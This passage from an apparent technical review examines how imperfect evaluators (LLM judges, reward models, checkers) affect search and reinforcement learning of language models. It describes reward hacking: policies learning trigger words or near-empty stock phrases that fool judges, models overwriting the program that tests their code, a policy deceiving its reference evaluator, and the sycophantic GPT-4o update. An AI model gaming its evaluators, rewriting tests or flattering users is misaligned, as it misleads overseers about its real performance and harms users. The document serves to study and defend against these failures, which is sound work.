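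Voting alone recovered most of the accuracy lost by the beam search that used V. The solutions in the final beam often agreed on the right answer when the highest-scoring one was wrong, and counting their answers took almost no computation. VGSC was better still, but it used about a third more computation than the best beam search and more than six times as much as a plain majority vote. It also needs a trained model for Q and a suitable α. The larger limitation is that voting requires short answers that a program can match, and two informal proofs or two pieces of medical advice hardly ever agree word for word.

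Merging duplicate states stops a search from spending its effort on many wordings of one idea. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) converts each new partial solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups solutions whose lists are close together. The search treats each group as one state and can score it by averaging its members' scores, which reduces errors that come from phrasing.

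On GSM8K, merging cut the text generated by best-first search from 2,470 tokens per problem to 880 and raised accuracy from 82.4% to 83.6%. Best-of-n got 81.9% with 830 tokens. For MCTS on MATH, merging cut the text from 59,000 tokens to 20,300, and accuracy hardly changed. These figures don't account for training the model that compares meanings. Wang and colleagues had to fine-tune it because the standard version often overlooked differences between numbers. A search that merges a correct calculation with an incorrect one may continue from the incorrect one.

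## How models in training exploit an evaluator's errors

If a search picks a wrong answer because the evaluator scored it too highly, the error affects only that problem. Rewarding the answer in training changes parameters that the policy uses on every problem, so the same kind of answer becomes more likely on all of them.

GRPO can reinforce an evaluator's errors most strongly on hard problems. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, but the evaluator accepts one that consists of confident filler. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the filler gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242 = +3.87. When 4 of 16 attempts are right and the evaluator accepts only those, each gets +1.73, less than half as much. If the policy can't solve the problem at all, it learns to repeat only the filler.

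### The factor J

An evaluator that only accepts or rejects can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate, FP, is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The false negative rate, FN, is the share of right attempts that it rejects. On average, a right attempt earns 1 − FN and a wrong one earns FP, and the policy learns from the difference:

J = 1 − FP − FN

A perfect evaluator has a J of 1, one that accepts at random has a J of 0, and a negative J means that wrong attempts earn more than right ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how fast GRPO changes p, the policy's probability of a wrong attempt:

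rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the attempts are wrong, FP is 10% and FN is 20%, then J is 0.7 and J/σ is 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect evaluator, so the policy learns about 70% as fast. As long as J is positive, the policy eventually stops making wrong attempts, so errors affect only how fast it learns. When Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards while training a small model to write Python, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J.

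Gupta and Joshi quote error figures for two evaluators on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A language-model judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, and a rule-based checker had 0% and 10.4%. If we take these percentages as FP and FN, J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.50 for the judge and 0.90 for the checker.

That reading overstates the judge's performance, because the figures, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), are shares of all 500 answers, not of the wrong or the right ones. The judge wrongly accepted 168 answers and wrongly rejected 81. If 250 of the answers were right, it accepted 67% of the wrong ones and rejected 32% of the right ones, so its J is almost exactly 0. No other split gives it a J above 0.04. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers, so its J is 0.79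 with the same even split.

A developer who knows an evaluator's false positive rate (FP) and false negative rate (FN) can correct for random errors on average. Cai and colleagues do this by replacing each observed reward r with (r − FP)/J, where J = 1 − FP − FN. With an FP of 10% and an FN of 20%, an accepted attempt counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. Right attempts then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect evaluator. The correction assumes that the rates stay fixed, which is a poor assumption if the policy can learn to cause the errors.

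### Random errors and exploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion from their 58 studies is that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt is right, and systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the attempt, such as its format or whether it contains a certain word. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce that feature.

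Policies can improve despite a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, giving an average J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were all correct.

In such results, evaluator errors mostly slow learning, but there are exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. Real training runs also stop after a fixed time, so slower learning can mean a worse final model. In the Python experiment, accuracy reached 20.8% with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

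### Planting an error on purpose

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested exploitable errors directly. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. The models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct checker. The researchers then added one fault at a time to the checker:

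| Planted fault | What the policy learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | To avoid the format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer in English | To answer in Chinese, or to confuse the language detector | Much slower learning, then recovery |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | To approximate | Accuracy levelled off early |
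| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | To open with that word and calculate as before | Accuracy levelled off early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | To write code and make up its output | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% with the "python" fault, instead of 85.6%, and 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault. Accuracy levels off once every attempt contains the trigger, because all attempts then earn a reward of 1 and GRPO has no differences in reward to train on. Accuracy collapses when the behaviour that comes with the trigger makes the answers worse, because training then pushes the policy away from sound calculation.

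Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage. They score each attempt as GRPO would with a perfect checker, then average the scores of the attempts that contain the trigger. If two of four attempts are right, each right one scores +1 and each wrong one −1. A trigger that appears only in the two wrong attempts has a conditional advantage of −1. In their tests, common triggers led to collapse when this value was negative and to an early plateau when it was positive. When the value was negative but the trigger was rare, the policy dropped the trigger before it could bring in much reward.

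A developer who measures J only before training can't use it to predict any of this. If 5% of wrong attempts contain the trigger when training starts and the checker makes no other mistakes, J is 0.95, which looks excellent. Once every attempt contains the trigger, FP is 100% and J is 0. A lower initial error rate isn't necessarily safer. When the researchers narrowed the range of accepted answers to one side of the right answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the policy ended up worse. They suggest that the policy learned from the one-sided range to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

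### Judges that accept almost nothing

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault that nobody had planted. It appeared while they were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, which had the reference answer and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, because the judge accepted stock phrases that introduce a solution, even with no solution after them. Gupta and Joshi report that a single phrase eventually made up 94% of the outputs.

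Zhao and colleagues then gave ten near-empty responses, including lone punctuation marks, to a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, Llama3-70B accepted 66% of them on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 less than 1%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9%, so larger judges weren't always better at rejecting these responses. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Having a judge reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't reliably help.

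Whether a policy finds such an error is partly luck. Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy ten times against a judge that answered only yes or no. Five runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. Earlier training also matters. Khalifa and colleagues let eight models overwrite the program that tested their code, and only two learned to do so. When the researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating, two of the six started cheating within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed.

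An evaluator's type also affects how easily it can be exploited. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared evaluators of mathematical answers and found that simple patterns, such as garbled text, easily fooled all the judges that write out a verdict, including those trained specifically for the task. Evaluators that output only a score resisted these patterns. They aren't safe in general, though, since in the study from Meta and Yale, policies exploited every judge that scored open-ended responses without reasoning.

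Process evaluators have similar weaknesses when developers use them as the reward. In the *VeriGate* experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy dropped from 71% to 31% on GSM8K when its reward was a process evaluator's score for the whole solution. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against another process evaluator, then rephrased the policy's solutions without changing their reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. The policy had evidently learned some mathematics, but it had also learned to write in a style that the evaluator scored highly.

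### Evidence against a simple rule

False positives don't always get worse during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained models from three families on programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. These faults were already in the original tests rather than planted for the experiment. They report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and that undeserved reward didn't grow over 800 steps.

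The likely reason is that these errors were specific to particular tasks. The weakest 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the undeserved reward, and a program that wrongly passes one task's tests seldom passes another's, so the policy has no general exploit to learn. This fits the claim that exploitability matters most, but it also means that known false positives don't by themselves show that an evaluator is unsafe to train on.

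The frequency of errors still matters. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. This lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The model can't control which references are wrong, so the harm here grew with the error rate.

The claim that training reinforces exploitable errors is also partly circular, because Gupta and Joshi define an exploitable error as one that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce. The claim is useful only if developers can identify these errors beforehand. In the arithmetic experiments, conditional advantage and initial frequency identify them, but calculating these two measures requires correct labels and a trigger that the developer already knows about.

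The choice of models is the strongest reason for caution. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a model from the Qwen family. These models sometimes improve even when the reward carries no information. In one experiment, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of 0, so the model should have learned nothing from them. Llama models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest 55% of the time, compared with 4% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about how much this explains.

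The training results from Cai and colleagues show the same divide. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, as a percentage:

| Policy | Before training | Rule-based checker as reward | Judge as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 |

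Every policy did better with the checker as its reward than with the judge. The three policies built on Qwen still improved with the judge, but the Llama policy got worse. If the judge's J was near 0 here too, some of the Qwen gains may have depended little on its verdicts. Most of the policies in the review were small and most of the tasks were mathematical, so the results may not apply to large models or to medical advice.

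### Rewards from a majority vote

A policy can also generate its own reward, without an answer key or judge. The training program samples several of the policy's answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the attempts that agree with it.

When a program rewards the attempts that match the most common answer, most of the rewards can be correct even if that answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 20 and none of 16 attempts finds it. Three attempts answer 12, and the other 13 all give different answers. The program wrongly rewards the three that answered 12 but correctly gives nothing to the other 13, so 81% of the rewards are correct. In the experiment that introduced this method, 37% of the most common answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Training this way raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition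 math problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%, though the model may have seen some of those problems before.

As training continues, the policy's answers become more alike, which removes this advantage. If all 16 attempts give the answer 12, they all earn the full reward and all 16 rewards are wrong. The reward measures only agreement, so the policy can always raise it by giving the same answer every time. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by He and colleagues in which every reward that models derived from their own outputs eventually led to collapse on large training sets. Even the most stable settings collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In a run from a different study, the share of correct attempts fell from 44% to 2.4%.

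Average accuracy can hide the early stages of this. Another study tracked individual problems and found that training made models lose the ability to solve 21.6% of them and gain the ability to solve only 0.7%, yet single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. The models had become more consistent on problems they already solved most of the time, and had stopped solving problems they used to get right in a minority of attempts.

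### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An exploitable reward also affected ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

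As an invented example, suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the reward from users scores the flattering reply 0.8 higher. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the candid reply scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24 higher overall. If the two rewards have equal weight, the flattering reply scores 0.15 higher, so training pushes the policy toward flattery even though neither evaluator has changed.

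OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. A small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which favours replies that please people in the moment.

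This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and didn't publish a comparison with and without the new reward. But the case shows that the pattern isn't limited to small models and arithmetic. Here, a few people who talked to the model also noticed something that hadn't shown up in the measurements.

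### Retraining the judge on its failures

The obvious remedy is to train a judge on the answers that fooled it, labelled as wrong. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and added these to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the near-empty responses, although on one benchmark the larger judge still accepted some of them about 5% of the time. The smaller judge agreed with people as well as it had before. The training data didn't include the test phrases, so the judges had learned more than a list of phrases to reject. But the researchers tested the judges only on fixed responses and didn't use them to reward a model during training.

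Li, Wu and Liu retrained their judge on discovered failures and tested it in training. Retraining cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses they had seen on two datasets. A new search for weaknesses then found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9–31% of the time. So retraining removes the errors that are easiest to find, which may be enough for a run of limited length. A longer run or a more capable policy is more likely to find the rest.

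Refreshing the evaluator during training extends the same idea to errors that appear as the policy changes, but it works only if the evaluator receives new information. When one group rewarded a policy for its own confidence, the policy exploited a frozen scorer after about 100 steps, whereas a scorer that updated along with the policy lasted for all 150 steps of the run. Updated scorers also collapsed in longer runs by other groups. Answers newly marked by experts do provide new information, but the delay between refreshes still matters. In the experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, the collapsed runs had settled on their empty outputs within about 170 steps.

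### Occasional trusted checks

Egashira and colleagues also tried using a correct checker on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. With the faults that had made accuracy level off, using the correct checker on one step in ten was enough for the policy to improve almost as far as it did with a correct checker throughout, though more slowly. With the fault that had caused collapse, one step in ten only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required the correct checker on one step in two.

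In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Every attempt then earned a reward of 1 on the training steps scored by the faulty evaluator, so the policy learned nothing from those steps. It learned only from the steps scored by trusted checks, so this method doesn't repair the evaluator.

Using trusted checks on some of the training steps also takes too many checks for many of the tasks that need a learned evaluator. These runs had 500 steps with 256 attempts each, so checking one step in ten takes 12,800 trusted checks, and checking one in two takes 64,000. A program can check that many sums in seconds, but a panel of doctors can't review that many pieces of medical advice.

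Choosing which answers to check can reduce how much checking is needed. In a study of self-generated rewards that Gupta and Joshi cite, supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the labels, but not when they chose the problems at random. Another group had the proof checker Lean test the majority answer before rewarding it. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained with the answer key, averaging 35.4% versus 35.6% in one case. Both results come from mathematics, where there is a correct answer that someone can supply or a proof checker can confirm.

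## How to tell whether an evaluator can be optimised against

Developers usually choose an evaluator by its accuracy on a benchmark, which measures only the first of three properties they need. *Agreement* is how often the evaluator's verdicts match trusted labels on a fixed set of attempts. *Selection value* is how much results improve when a program uses the evaluator to choose among a policy's samples. *Training value* is how well a policy performs on a trusted measure after training with the evaluator's score as its reward.

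Agreement counts all attempts equally, but selection depends on the few with the highest scores. The evaluator described earlier gives its top score to one attempt in a thousand regardless of quality. Fewer than one pair in 500 includes such an attempt, so a test on pairs would barely detect the fault, even though the fault makes best-of-5,000 useless. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar theoretical result, that the accuracy selection can reach depends on how the evaluator behaves at thresholds so strict that almost no wrong attempt passes, and that tests with few samples can't predict this.

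An evaluator that is good at selecting solutions isn't necessarily good for training either. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues find that process evaluators are better than outcome evaluators at ranking finished solutions, but no better as rewards during reinforcement learning. They suspect that process evaluators have been trained on too little data, which makes their scores noisier.

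### What the main benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks for evaluators measure agreement. The original RewardBench gives the evaluator a prompt and two responses, and counts a success if the preferred response scores higher. By mid-2025, a leading reward model, Skywork-27B, scored 98.1% on its reasoning section and 93.0% on safety, which left little room to distinguish better models. Other tests are harder or more specialised:

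| Benchmark | The evaluator's task | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the best of four responses | Programs for some subjects, models and people for others |
| ProcessBench | Find the first wrong step, or report that there is none | Experts who marked 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems |
| PRMBench | Judge every step of a solution | Errors that a language model planted in correct solutions |
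| JudgeBench | Pick the correct response from a pair | Questions with known answers |

When RewardBench 2 came out in 2025, reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the change from comparing two responses to picking the best of four. An evaluator that gets 90% of pairs right would pick the best of four only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its three comparisons were independent.

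ProcessBench scores an evaluator by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on faulty ones, which penalises an imbalance between the two. An evaluator that passes 95% of the sound solutions but finds the error in only 40% of the faulty ones scores 56%, and one that passes everything scores 0. When ProcessBench appeared in late 2024, the available process evaluators did worse on it than general language models simply prompted to look for errors. On JudgeBench, from the same year, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing.

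Judges still differ widely on newer tests. Gupta and Joshi report results from RubricEval (2026), which tests whether judges can tell if a response meets a rubric's criteria. On the harder half of its disputed criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges (the average of their accuracy on met and unmet criteria) ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Liu and colleagues recommend measuring best-of-n results as well as accuracy, and one benchmark they list, RMB, includes such a test. A best-of-n test comes closer than accuracy to measuring selection value, but it doesn't show what happens when a policy trains against the evaluator.

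### Less accurate judges can train better policies

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares a checklist judge with specialised reward models. Qwen2.5-72B wrote a checklist for each user instruction and scored responses on every item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 scores per item. Where possible, a program also checked the item, for example by looking for a required word. The researchers used the weighted totals to pick the better of two responses to each instruction, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these choices with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same model on choices made by the reward models Skywork-27B and ArmoRM.

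The first two columns of figures show the evaluators' accuracy on RewardBench. The rest show the policies' scores on tests of following instructions:

| Evaluator | Reasoning | Safety | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Checklist judge | 88.5 | 71.4 | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
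| Skywork-27B | 98.1 | 93.0 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 97.3 | 90.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |

Only the checklist judge improved the policy on all five benchmarks, although it was the least accurate of the three evaluators on both sections of RewardBench shown here. Skywork-27B trained a better policy on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, so the checklist's advantage was mainly on instructions with detailed requirements. The mismatch between RewardBench accuracy and training results is partly because RewardBench tests safety, which the five benchmarks don't cover.

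Two features of the experiment limit what it can show. For the RewardBench test, the model wrote its checklists from the instruction alone, but for training it also used sample responses of varying quality, which produced better checklists. DPO also used a fixed set of choices, so the policy had little chance to find the judge's errors. Still, in early trials the policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers dealt with this by adding to every checklist a requirement to address the request directly.

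A large gain in an evaluator's accuracy can also make little difference to training. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. On 6,122 labelled examples, most of them were about 97% accurate, compared with 66% for Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points.

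The 31-point gap in accuracy exaggerates the difference that matters in training. The examples included multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify handles badly. On mathematics alone, the accuracies were about 96% and 87%. Gupta and Joshi also note that policies learn to put their answers in the format Math-Verify accepts. Errors that lower Math-Verify's accuracy on a fixed set of other models' answers can therefore disappear once a policy trains against it.

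### Errors become harder to detect as the policy improves

An evaluator can miss a larger share of wrong solutions when they come from a stronger model. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models by having them solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the reference answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison included only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the gap can't be explained by the two models failing on different problems.

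The weaker models' wrong solutions more often had obvious faults, such as contradictions. A stronger model might miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake, which leaves fewer obvious faults for a judge to notice.

The effect on selection can be large. Suppose half of a policy's solutions are right and the judge accepts 95% of those. If it rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 75% of the solutions it accepts are right. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong ones, J falls from 0.63 to 0.12 and 53% of the solutions it accepts are right, barely better than the 50% without selection.

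With strong policies, GPT-4o improved selection hardly more than the small Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the errors. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% even as they got better at solving problems. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so their own mistakes led them to reject correct solutions. In a sample of wrongly rejected solutions to hard problems, 39% of the judges' analyses contained such a mistake.

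This experiment compared different models rather than one policy at different stages of training. Some of the fall from 68% to 17% may also be because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer and may share blind spots, although nearly all the judges showed the same general pattern. There is less direct evidence from training. Gupta and Joshi cite one process evaluator that became less accurate as a policy trained against it, but they only hypothesise that the same happens to checkers with reference answers.

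### Several judges can share the same errors

Adding judges helps much less if they make the same mistakes. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 98% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which the errors of nine leading models were so closely correlated that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. A vote between two judges who are each right 80% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss, is no more accurate than one judge alone.

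A standard formula for the effective number of votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 reduces the effective number of votes to two. At that correlation, adding more judges cannot raise the effective number above 2.3.

Weighting the votes to account for shared errors may recover a little of the loss. In Kohli's study, it closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. In another group's tests, a similar method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and was robust to two of the stock phrases that fool judges. Neither group used the combined verdicts to train a policy.

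### Why no level of accuracy is safe

Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Yan and colleagues in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The two judges that Aggarwal and colleagues tested, at 82.7% and 95.2%, fit roughly the same pattern. A developer whose judge falls in the lower range has good reason to worry that training with it will make the policy worse.

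But these figures don't establish a general threshold. Accuracy depends on the mix of attempts in the test, so if 92% of them are right, a judge that accepts everything is 92% accurate and has a J of 0. Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong attempts, a judge with 81% accuracy might reject 38% of the right ones or accept 38% of the wrong ones, and a policy can exploit only the second kind of error.

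An evaluator's accuracy does not always show whether it can be optimised against. In experiments, Qwen2.5-7B improved greatly with only 60% of its rewards correct, while a checker with one planted trigger word can start out more than 97% accurate and still cause a collapse during training.

### A testing procedure

A better test measures the evaluator on the policy that will train against it, and repeats the measurement after training:

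1. Sample attempts from the untrained policy, get trusted labels for them, and calculate the false positive and false negative rates separately, for easy and hard tasks.
2. Run best-of-n with increasing n and have trusted reviewers check the winners.
3. Probe for triggers with empty responses, stock phrases, self-praise, irrelevant detail and other tricks that have worked on similar evaluators.
4. During training, regularly score new samples with a reference that plays no part in the reward.
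5. After training, measure both error rates again on the policy's new attempts. Have people compare its responses with those of the untrained policy, without knowing which is which.

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting standard that includes both error rates at the start and end, adversarial probes and a reference score, but not the human comparison. They also ask for repeated runs and more than one family of models.

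Estimating the false positive rate doesn't take many labels. If the rate is about 10%, labelling 140 wrong attempts gives an estimate accurate to about 5 percentage points either way. Rare faults are harder to find this way. If one attempt in a thousand gets an undeserved top score, it takes about 3,000 random attempts to have a 95% chance of including one. But 63% of best-of-1,000 winners have such a score, so checking ten winners will almost certainly reveal the fault. This takes 10,000 samples but only ten expert verdicts, so when experts are the main expense, it is an inexpensive way to test the evaluator before training against it.

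An evaluator can pass the probes and still be unsafe. Gupta and Joshi report that one process evaluator withstood attacks that used its own gradients to search for weaknesses, but a policy still learned to exploit it in training. Some probes also exaggerate the danger. When Li, Wu and Liu searched a judge's own likely outputs for trigger words, they raised false positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions to a response produced rates of 27.5–58% on judges built on Llama, and at most 23% on those built on Qwen and Gemma. A short trial training run is a useful further test because it shows which triggers the policy can find for itself.

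Detecting a small change in quality takes many human comparisons. If reviewers prefer the trained policy's responses 60% of the time, 100 comparisons are just enough to distinguish this from an even split. If they prefer them 55% of the time, it takes about 400.

### Checking the reference

A policy can also deceive the reference, as happened with gpt-oss-120b in the study from Meta and Yale. A second language model is a weak safeguard if its errors resemble the evaluator's, so the reference should use different evidence where possible, such as the result of running a program, a source or an expert's judgment. Developers can also include tasks whose answers they know but withhold from both the evaluator and the reference. The policy has deceived the reference if the reference score rises on those tasks while accuracy doesn't.

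Developers can test a reference directly by planting faults. For an informal proof, they could take a correct attempt by the trained policy, remove a necessary case, and adjust the rest so it still reads smoothly. Obvious faults would be too easy a test, because strong models' errors tend to be consistent with the reasoning around them. A reference that gives the altered proofs high marks can't show that the policy has improved.

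Human reviewers need the same test. Length or flattery can sway them, so asking them to find specific faults is safer than asking only which response they prefer. If reviewers find 70% of the planted faults and report real faults in 7% of the other attempts, the true share with faults is probably nearer 10%. This correction assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. That becomes less likely the longer a policy trains against an evaluator that misses the same faults as the reviewers.
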